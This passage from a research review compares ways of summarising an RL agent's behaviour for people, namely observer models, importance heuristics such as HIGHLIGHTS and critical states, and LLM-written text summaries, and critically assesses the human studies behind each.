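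The summary people saw may also have affected how they reasoned. In the gridworld, 12 of the 20 goal-seekers had seen the IRL summary, which shows the agent travelling along short paths. Of the 14 answers coded as imitation in the paper's appendix, 10 came from people who had seen the IL summary, which shows scattered single arrows. (The main analysis counts 11 imitators, possibly because it leaves out three people who followed the general direction of the arrows.) A difference this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time, so the evidence is weak. If the effect is real, a designer can't simply find out how someone reasons and choose a summary to match, because the summary may change that person's reasoning.

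Self-reports may be inaccurate because people described their reasoning only after the task and may have reconstructed it from their answers. One of the researchers classified the descriptions and another checked the result, which is less reliable than having two people classify them independently. The descriptions can also be ambiguous. For example, someone who wrote that she "compared" the charts may have been matching shapes or looking for the effects of a drug.

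The contrast between the two tasks is also hard to interpret. Lage and colleagues suggest that people may turn to imitation in unfamiliar domains, but the HIV task differed from the gridworld in other ways too. Participants didn't know what the drugs did to the biomarkers, so they couldn't plan a treatment even if they guessed the program's goal. In the gridworld, they could see where each move led. People may also have looked for the closest match simply because the HIV data appeared as rows of bar charts. To separate these explanations, researchers could teach people the drugs' effects and see whether more of them start to reason about goals.

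### Explanations collected during teaching

In a thesis dated May 2025 and published online in August 2026, Narayan asked people for their reasons while they were still learning. The 39 participants learned about the delivery robot and the skateboard game through demonstrations, tests and feedback. The control group of 14 only drew the robot's route in each test. Another 13 also explained their answers, and the remaining 12 saw a wrong route, explained the mistake and then gave a corrected route with their reasons.

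The two groups that had to explain themselves wrote 363 explanations. Two coders sorted these into imitation, reward inference, restatements of the task, comments on the person's own understanding, and everything else. They agreed on 78% of the 72 explanations that both coded. Coders who assigned categories at random, using each category as often as they did, would have agreed on about 40%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.63.

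Narayan classified each person by the kind of explanation they gave most often. Of the 25 people, 15 were mainly reward reasoners and only 2 were mainly imitators. Four mostly restated the task, 3 mostly commented on their confusion or confidence, and 1 fitted none of these groups. Some explanations read almost like descriptions of the observer model. One person wrote that the green shape, which stood for a recharging station, would add too much distance to be worth it. Another was "testing my theory of green's value". Unlike most of the gridworld participants, these people were weighing one feature against another.

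The thesis concludes that these explanations validate the assumption that people learn a robot's policy through IRL. The explanations show that people can think in terms of costs and trade-offs, but with only 25 people, the share of reward reasoners in a larger group could plausibly be from about 40% to 77%. The explanations also don't show that people draw the same conclusions from a demonstration as the model does, because someone can say that mud isn't worth crossing and still be badly wrong about its cost.

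The teaching probably also encouraged this way of thinking. Lee and colleagues had designed the curriculum around reward inference, with one trade-off at a time. Since the games again showed objects as plain coloured shapes, participants had to find out what each shape was worth. Explanations about saving energy counted as restating the instructions, which suggests that people already knew the robot was trying to do this. For the group that saw wrong routes, Narayan chose common mistakes from the earlier study, such as underestimating the energy needed to cross mud. It is hard to explain why a route is wrong in this setting without mentioning energy use.

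Asking for explanations may also have changed people's reasoning. Narayan used the prompts to teach as well as to measure reasoning, because research on education suggests that students learn better when they explain their answers. The prompts had no detectable effect on performance. The three groups did not differ significantly in how many routes they got right, either straight after the lesson ($p = 0.53$) or a day or so later ($p = 0.87$), and the results for lost reward were similar. The groups that gave explanations seemed to remember the policy better over that day, but this difference was not significant, and 5 of the 13 people who only explained their own answers did not return for the later test.

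Reward reasoners scored better than most of the other groups, as they did in the gridworld. But there were 15 reward reasoners and only 1 to 4 people in each of the other groups, and the thesis reports no significance test for the comparison. Some of the difference also comes from how the categories were defined, since people who mainly wrote about how confused they were would probably do badly whatever kind of reasoning they used.

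A study could test how much the curriculum matters by giving one group these lessons and another group varied examples chosen for an IL observer, then asking both groups for the same explanations. If most people in the second group still wrote about costs, the case for reward inference would be much stronger.

### Knowledge, habits and scripts

People may also explain behaviour in ways that neither observer model includes. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, studied what people infer about agents that are still learning. They first interviewed nine people who watched a program learn to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes. Of the 264 statements they collected, 23 were about the program's goals, 36 about what it knew, 50 about how it made decisions and 18 about how it learned.

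In a second study, 34 people watched videos of a cleaning robot and a robot arm at early, middle and late stages of training. After every video, they answered an open question on each of these four themes, which gave 816 responses. Because the questionnaire asked about all four themes, the responses don't measure how often people would think of each one unprompted, but they do show the range of explanations people find natural. Some thought the robot repeated movements that had worked before, while others thought it planned ahead. Some said it had no goal or didn't yet know enough.

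If the delivery robot makes a two-step detour around a mud tile, an IRL observer infers that the robot dislikes mud, but a person might think that it hasn't discovered the shorter route. The observer models covered so far exclude this explanation because they assume that the agent knows its surroundings. In the second study, statements about missing knowledge almost disappeared by the last stage of training, so the problem may be small for an agent that has finished learning, at least if the observer knows that it has.

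People also attributed goals to the agent that were not in its reward. One interviewee inferred that it wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although the reward had no separate term for safety. Someone who believes this might expect the agent to keep well away from a hole even where the shortest path runs beside it. The study didn't ask people to predict actions, so we don't know how often these beliefs would have led to wrong predictions.

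Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, start from the idea that much everyday behaviour follows a script, such as waiting for the green light and then crossing. Their method, ROTE, uses a large language model to write short computer programs that could have produced the actions seen so far. It gives each program a probability based on how well it fits those actions, then runs the most probable programs to predict what comes next. ROTE resembles an observer who weighs candidate policies, but it does not need a list of them in advance. It could, for example, generate a program for a robot that avoids mud only on its left.

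To compare ROTE with people, the researchers asked 10 participants to act out routines in a grid world, such as patrolling the edges or carrying blocks to a corner. Another 25 people watched 20 steps of this behaviour and predicted the next five. ROTE was about as accurate as these observers, and more accurate than two other programs, one that inferred goals and beliefs and one that learned to imitate actions.

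People may not think in scripts, even though they predicted as accurately as ROTE. ROTE did better than people on some repetitive routines, such as moving up until blocked and then down. People did better on behaviour with a clear aim, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner, and on at least one routine, a clockwise patrol. If people relied on scripts as ROTE does, we would expect them to do well on the simplest scripts. Jha and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether ROTE's programs match the way people reason about others. They tested ROTE only on prediction, not on choosing demonstrations.

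People seem to care about the rule behind an agent's behaviour. In *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior*, Bigelow and Ullman (2025) showed 598 participants pairs of maze-solving programs with their code and asked which program was better. In some pairs, both programs made the same moves and failed, but one would have solved many more mazes. Participants tended to prefer that one. However, they could read the code, so the study doesn't show whether they could have worked out the rule by watching.

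### Why a person and a model disagree

People may answer differently from the observer model because they use another kind of inference. Researchers could test for this without relying on what people say about themselves. In the gridworld study, the simulated IL observer got seven of the nine questions right with the IL summary and the IRL observer got two right, so they disagreed on at least five. With the IRL summary, the IL observer got one right and the IRL observer got all nine, so they disagreed on at least eight. Lage and colleagues report how often people were correct, but they could also have checked whether people's mistakes matched those of either observer. Someone who repeatedly makes the IL observer's mistakes is probably imitating.

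People can also make the expected kind of inference but base it on different features. Some gridworld participants thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said that only tile colours mattered to it. Like the IRL observer, they inferred a goal, but they inferred it from position. If most of the blue tiles in a summary are near the centre, the demonstrations support both this belief and the correct one. To correct the mistake, the summary should show the agent moving away from the centre to reach a blue tile. A summary chosen using either simulated observer would include such an example only by chance, because neither observer's features include position. It would help to give the simulated observers features that people might notice, even if the agent ignores them.

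Limits of memory and attention can cause errors even when the model has the right inference and features. Memory can't explain much of the low accuracy in the HIV task, because the summary stayed on screen, but attention might. A simulated IL observer compares every new patient with all 12 charts, which makes 108 six-bar comparisons over nine questions. The participants' incentive was a bonus of at most a dollar, and one wrote, "I basically gave up." Some participants in Narayan's study gave very short or nonsensical explanations, which may also reflect a lack of effort.

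The same mistake can have different causes. In Huang and colleagues' driving study, people who had seen the car merge only in front of other vehicles did badly when it merged behind. They may have been imitating the examples, or they may have inferred the car's goals but overlooked how fast the other vehicle was going. They may also have forgotten details of the earlier scenes. Leaving those scenes on screen would help people who had forgotten them, and marking the vehicles' speeds would help people who had overlooked them. People who were imitating would still need to see an example of the car merging behind.

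## Comparisons with importance heuristics

Observer models mispredict people often enough to raise the question of whether modelling the observer is worthwhile. An importance heuristic scores each state by how much the agent's choice of action matters there, so it needs no model of the observer. It also takes much less computation. Whether it teaches people less depends on what they need to know about the agent.

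### Why the two approaches pick different states

Suppose the delivery robot's route runs along the edge of a loading dock. Driving off the edge would score 100 points less than staying on the path, so the gap between its best and worst actions is 100. Later it reaches a mud tile, which it can avoid by taking two extra steps. Going around loses 6 points, and driving through loses 7 (4 for the steps and 3 for the mud). If these are its only options, the gap is 1. A heuristic that uses this gap to choose a single demonstration will show the robot staying on the dock.

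Suppose an observer knows that a fall is disastrous and thinks the penalty for crossing a mud tile could be anything from 0 to 10. The dock demonstration teaches her nothing, because she expects the robot to stay on the dock whatever the mud penalty is. Seeing the robot take a two-step detour around mud rules out a fifth of her range, and seeing it cross a mud tile to avoid a four-step detour rules out three fifths, although the gap is only 1 point in each case. A method that models this observer will choose the two mud maps and leave out the dock.

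This follows from the geometry of the exact observer. Take a state with two actions, where $a$ is better than $b$, and write $\Delta\mu = \mu(s,a) - \mu(s,b)$ for the difference in feature totals. The importance of the state is $I(s) = w^* \cdot \Delta\mu$, where $w^*$ are the agent's true weights. The observer keeps the weights $w$ for which $w \cdot \Delta\mu \ge 0$, and the distance from the true weights to the edge of this region is

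$$\frac{I(s)}{\lVert \Delta\mu \rVert}$$

When the distance is small, the demonstration rules out weights that are only slightly wrong. So among choices whose outcomes differ by the same amount, the most important ones constrain the weights least. The size of that difference also matters. If the robot takes an eight-step detour around three mud tiles, the gap is again 1 point and the importance score is the same as for the first detour, but the distance falls from 0.45 to 0.12 and the observer learns that the penalty for mud is at least 2.67.

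A real person may not notice a difference of 1 point, so using models of approximate observers avoids some of these close choices. But an approximate observer doesn't learn anything about mud from the dock either.

The dock becomes the better demonstration if the observer wants to know whether the robot is competent. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that its edge sensor is faulty, in which case it would drive off the dock. A faulty edge sensor doesn't affect how the robot handles mud, so she learns nothing about the sensor from the detour. If she sees the robot stay on the dock, she can rule out the fault. A heuristic finds this demonstration without any information about her concerns. An observer model finds it only if the candidates include a robot with a faulty sensor, and models that infer a reward usually exclude such a robot because they assume that the agent behaves optimally.

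Even with the right candidates, the choice depends on how the method measures understanding. If the robot meets mud far more often than docks, a method that counts correct predictions may select the mud. A method that measures regret would instead assign 10 points on average to her doubt about the sensor at the dock (10% of 100), and at most 1 point to a wrong prediction at the mud tile.

In a 2019 thesis, Huang uses the two kinds of demonstration to show different things, the first a robot's objectives and the second which situations it can handle. One example robot heads for a blue square and avoids grey ones, and the demonstration that best shows its objectives in the thesis's small grid starts in the bottom right corner. Another robot has two goals of different value, and to show its policy Huang picks the one state where moving up is much better than moving right.

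The heuristic can also miss important states, because it scores them using the agent's own estimates. If the robot has never learned that falling is bad, its $Q$ values at the dock are close together and the summary omits the dock. In their 2018 paper on critical states, Huang and colleagues call this a false negative and give the example of a car that hasn't learned that it must stop at a red light. The observer can only catch such a fault by noticing that the red light is missing from the summary.

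### Human evidence for the heuristics

Amir and Amir tested HIGHLIGHTS in 2018 with three agents that play a version of Pac-Man. They trained the agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and the trained agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Participants watched summaries of two agents side by side, without seeing the score, and chose which agent should play on their behalf. They earned 10 cents for each correct choice.

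In the first experiment, 40 people compared every pair of agents under three kinds of summary: HIGHLIGHTS, random clips, and the first clips of the agent's play. In the second, 48 people saw HIGHLIGHTS, random clips, and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a variant that avoids near-copies. The table gives the odds ratios for choosing the better agent. For example, if 60% of people chose correctly with random clips, an odds ratio of 2.38 would mean that 78% did so with HIGHLIGHTS.

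| Comparison | Experiment | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS against first clips | 1 | 12.09 |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | 1 | 2.38 |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | 2 | 3.06 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against random clips | 2 | 5.15 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against HIGHLIGHTS, two weakest agents only | 2 | 4.2 |

All of these differences are significant, although for the second row the paper gives $p = 0.001$ and the test statistic implies about 0.008. The advantage over the first clips was very large partly because those clips misled people. The best agent seemed to take more risks early in the game, so people often preferred the worst one.

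This is good evidence that importance scores help people recognise a capable agent. In this game the important moments are when Pac-Man is close to a ghost or a power pellet, and they show directly whether the agent can escape and score. But participants did not have to predict what an agent would do next, and someone can see that one player is better without being able to say which way it will turn.

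People also relied heavily on single events. When they compared the two weakest agents using HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, they often mentioned a clip of the weaker one being caught. Without that clip, the summary might have helped them less. Amir and Amir recognise this risk and suggest also telling people how likely each situation is.

Huang and colleagues' first study of critical states used the video game Pong to test when people would take control from the agent. They divided 72 people among six conditions. In five, people saw a handmade set of critical states with at most one flaw, such as a missing state, an unnecessary one or a wrong action. In the other, they were told only that the agent wins 95% of its games. Everyone then returned to six situations they had already judged critical or not, and decided whether to take control of the paddle in each.

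A wrong action lowered people's trust sharply compared with a flawless set ($p < 0.0001$ on each of three ratings). A missing or unnecessary state had no significant effect on the ratings. This is a problem if observers are supposed to spot false negatives themselves, although Pong is so simple that people may have assumed the agent could handle situations missing from the set. Almost half of the people shown a flawless set still took control in the two situations that were critical, even though they had seen the agent respond correctly to a similar ball.

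In a second study in the same paper, Huang and colleagues showed people critical states from trained agents. They report that these people developed more appropriate trust than people who watched the agent act over time. As with HIGHLIGHTS, the participants were judging how far to rely on an agent, and high-stakes states are best suited to that kind of judgement.

### Direct comparisons

The only direct test of observer models against an importance score used simulated people. In their 2022 paper on AI Teacher, Qian and Unhelkar compared it with random examples, the observer-model algorithm from Huang's driving study, and Importance Advising, a 2014 method that uses the same best-minus-worst score as HIGHLIGHTS. When AI Teacher had the right model of the simulated users, it taught them best on all three robot tasks, and the algorithm from the driving study came second, so both methods that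 model the observer did better than the importance score. Qian and Unhelkar give the figures only in a supplement.

We would expect this result because the simulated users reasoned exactly as AI Teacher assumes, while the importance score was calculated without information about how they reason. The test shows that modelling an observer helps when the observer resembles the model, but it does not show that people resemble it.

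In their study with human participants, Qian and Unhelkar dropped the importance score and kept the algorithm that had come second. Qian and colleagues' 2024 work on Personalized Policy Summarization (PPS) didn't use an importance score either. Its simulations and human study both compared PPS with a version that didn't adapt to the individual. The other human studies of observer models also lack a comparison with importance heuristics. Huang's driving study used random scenes as its baseline, and Lage and colleagues compared two observer models with each other.

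Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, bring the two families closer together. They consider a person who supervises a self-driving car and can take over temporarily, but incurs a penalty for doing so. They object to summaries that aim to reproduce the agent's whole policy, because many states don't matter when deciding whether to take over. For example, a car that changes lanes needlessly on an empty road is behaving oddly, but the person has no reason to intervene.

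The researchers propose three ways to score a summary. Two of them use estimates of future reward, called $Q$ values. They train several neural networks to estimate these values from the summary alone, and several more to estimate them from all the recorded driving. One score measures how much the summary networks disagree, relative to the disagreement among the networks trained on all the data. A summary does best on this score when it makes outcomes clear in situations where they are otherwise hard to estimate. Because networks can agree on a wrong value, the other score measures how far the summary networks' average estimates are from those of the networks trained on all the data.

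The third score uses an imitator, much like the imitation-learning observer. A classifier learns from the summary $T$ to predict the agent's action, and the score is the average log-probability it gives to the agent's real actions in a separate set of states $\tilde{D}$:

$$\text{score}(T) = \frac{1}{|\tilde{D}|}\sum_{(s,a)\in\tilde{D}} \log P_T(a \mid s)$$

An action to which the classifier assigned a probability of 90% contributes −0.1 to the sum, and one to which it assigned 1% contributes −4.6, so confident mistakes count heavily. However, the average weights every recorded state equally. If most of the driving is on an empty road, most of the score comes from those states, which is what Menkes and colleagues had objected to.

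The user study tested only the imitator score. The car in the study drove well in three of four lanes, but in the leftmost lane it only accelerated or only braked. Each of the 160 participants saw a summary of five episodes, chosen to have either a high or a low score. They then picked the scene from each pair of paused scenes in which they would take over. Those who had seen the high-scoring summary chose better ($p = 0.02$).

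This shows that the score gives some information about how useful a summary is. But the comparison was with a summary picked for its low score, so it doesn't show that the imitator is better than a heuristic or even chance selection. If the low-scoring episodes included little driving in the leftmost lane, almost any varied summary would have done better. In an earlier pilot, Menkes and colleagues found that people who saw collisions in a summary tended to match it with other scenes that contained collisions, whatever the car's speed or lane changes. The imitator doesn't account for the special weight that people apparently give to collisions.

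There appears to be no human study that compares a summary chosen with an observer model to one chosen by importance, for the same agent and the same questions. We can't make this comparison using results from separate studies, because their participants did different tasks. HIGHLIGHTS clearly beat random clips when people were choosing between players, while Huang's best observer model alone did not significantly beat random scenes when people were predicting a car's path.

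A fair test would have to include both kinds of question. With the delivery robot, one group could see the dock and the other the mud, and both groups could then judge whether the robot is safe and predict its route on new maps. If the two approaches differ as the example suggests, each group should do better on a different task, and an overall score would hide the difference.

### Cost and scale

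HIGHLIGHTS needs the agent's $Q$ values and a way to run it. Amir and Amir simulated 50 games and calculated one score per step, in a single pass that could take place during training without extra computation. Finding critical states requires either $Q$ values or the agent's action probabilities. The probabilities are useful only if the agent acts randomly when its choice doesn't matter. Ordinary training can produce an agent that always takes the same action in a given state, which makes every state look critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used a training method that rewards randomness, but still found the $Q$ values more reliable.

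An observer model needs much more information than an importance heuristic. To model someone who infers a reward, the designers must know the reward features, how the environment responds to each action, and how the agent would behave under every set of weights the observer might believe in. In Huang's driving study, this means computing up to 21 million optimal trajectories, for 1,000 candidate weights in 21,216 environments. AI Teacher uses only 24 to 32 candidate policies for each robot, but each candidate requires solving the whole task again. The method must then search for demonstrations, and PPS must repeat this search while the person waits.

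These demands have kept the tests fairly small:

| Method | What it needs besides the agent | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS | $Q$ values and 50 simulated games | Pac-Man |
| AI Teacher | 24 to 32 candidate policies | 400 to about 80,000 states |
| PPS | 24 or 32 candidate policies and quiz answers | 400 and 1,600 states |
| Imitator score | Recorded episodes | Simulated highway |

An agent with fewer states can be harder for people to understand. Participants in the AI Teacher study found the recycling robot, with about 80,000 states, fairly intuitive. Many had the most trouble with the navigation robot, which has only 400, perhaps because it sometimes drives backwards. The number of states matters more for computation than for human understanding, because the computation requires what each candidate would do in every state.

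Work from 2025 and 2026 has mainly scaled up the imitation approach. The imitator score needs no reward features, list of candidates or model of the road, so Menkes and colleagues could apply it to a neural network that drives on a simulated highway. However, scoring each possible summary requires training a new classifier. There are too many sets of episodes to try them all, so Menkes and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which starts with random sets and repeatedly combines the ones with good scores.

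Methods that infer a reward have been applied only to small problems. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization*, Narayan's 2025 thesis and Larian and colleagues' 2026 work all use grid worlds.

### Comparing policies and describing them in words

*I Don't Think So* (2021) considers users who have to choose between two agents rather than understand one. It points out that HIGHLIGHTS summaries of two agents can look much the same even if one agent is far better overall, because both may act alike in the states with the highest importance scores. The paper therefore develops summaries that show where the agents disagree.

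*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) applied this idea to an agent that changes after feedback. In the study, 280 participants watched an agent collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a grid, and corrected actions they disagreed with. The system then switched to whichever of several pre-trained policies best matched the corrections. This happened five times, and the new policy was sometimes worse than the old one.

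One group only received a notice that the agent had been updated, and couldn't refuse the update. The others watched the old and new policies side by side and decided which to keep. The comparison took place on the board where they had given their feedback, on a random board, or on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. Choosing the board by score difference needs no observer model, because it uses only the two policies and the reward. But it works rather like a counterfactual, since the participant has just watched the old policy and may expect the agent to keep behaving that way.

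When an update made the agent worse on average across 18 boards, people who saw the board with the largest difference rejected the update 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the board from their feedback session. The reported test statistic matches 56 correct choices out of 77 in the first group and 29 out of 69 in the second. These counts are of individual updates, and some probably came from the same person, so the $p$-value of 0.0002 is somewhat too small, although the difference is still large.

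As with the dock and the mud, the best demonstration depended on what people had to judge. The familiar board was better for a narrower question. When an update improved the agent's performance on that board, 89.8% of people shown the familiar board chose correctly, compared with 77.7% of those shown the board with the largest difference.

People's satisfaction did not reflect these differences. On a seven-point scale, they rated the familiar board at 4.98, the board with the largest difference at 4.90 and the random board at 4.61, but none of these ratings differed significantly. They even found the familiar board better at showing how their feedback had changed the agent (5.06 against 4.55, $p = 0.042$), although it left them worse at recognising harmful updates. Amir and Amir found a similar mismatch in 2018. In their second experiment, people chose the better agent more often with HIGHLIGHTS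 than with random clips, but were no more confident in their choices.

*From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) replaces demonstrations with text. Its system, SySLLM, turns each step of an agent's behaviour into a sentence about what the agent sees and does. From these sentences, a large language model writes several summaries of the agent's goals and habits. The system then converts each summary into a vector that represents its meaning and keeps one that is moderately far from the average vector, so that it's neither too generic nor too unusual. If the record is too long for the language model, the system summarises it in parts and then summarises those summaries, as it did for an agent in Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft, where an episode lasts more than 200 steps.

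A study of 192 people compared text summaries with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos. The agents had to unlock a door on a small grid. One headed for its goal efficiently, one could see only the squares nearest to it, and one moved at random. Participants first watched two minutes of an agent's behaviour, then rated both kinds of summary. They rated the text higher on all eight measures, and 75.5% preferred it overall. Some said the text explained why the agent turned where it did, while the video left them to guess.

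In a second task, each person saw only one kind of summary and had to match it to one of three short videos. People did better than chance with both kinds, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between them for any of the three agents. With the short-sighted agent, those who read the text were more confident ($p = 0.0008$). The study therefore shows a strong preference for text but no clear gain in recognising an agent. Participants did not have to predict actions in new situations, and they saw no demonstrations chosen with an observer model.

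SySLLM's text summary drew on 50 whole episodes, while the video showed 20 short clips, so some of the preference for the text may come from its broader evidence. A video of the same length that showed typical behaviour as well as important moments might have done better.

Text can also contain false statements about the agent, whereas a clip shows something the agent really did. Admoni and colleagues had graduate students who work on such agents write their own summaries, then compared these with SySLLM's point by point. On a scale from 0 to 1, with half marks for partial matches, SySLLM's points averaged 0.84 for correctness. One summary included the claim that the agent often checked for walls, which all the experts rejected. The study used GPT-4 Turbo, a much weaker language model than those available in late 2026, so newer models may make fewer such mistakes.
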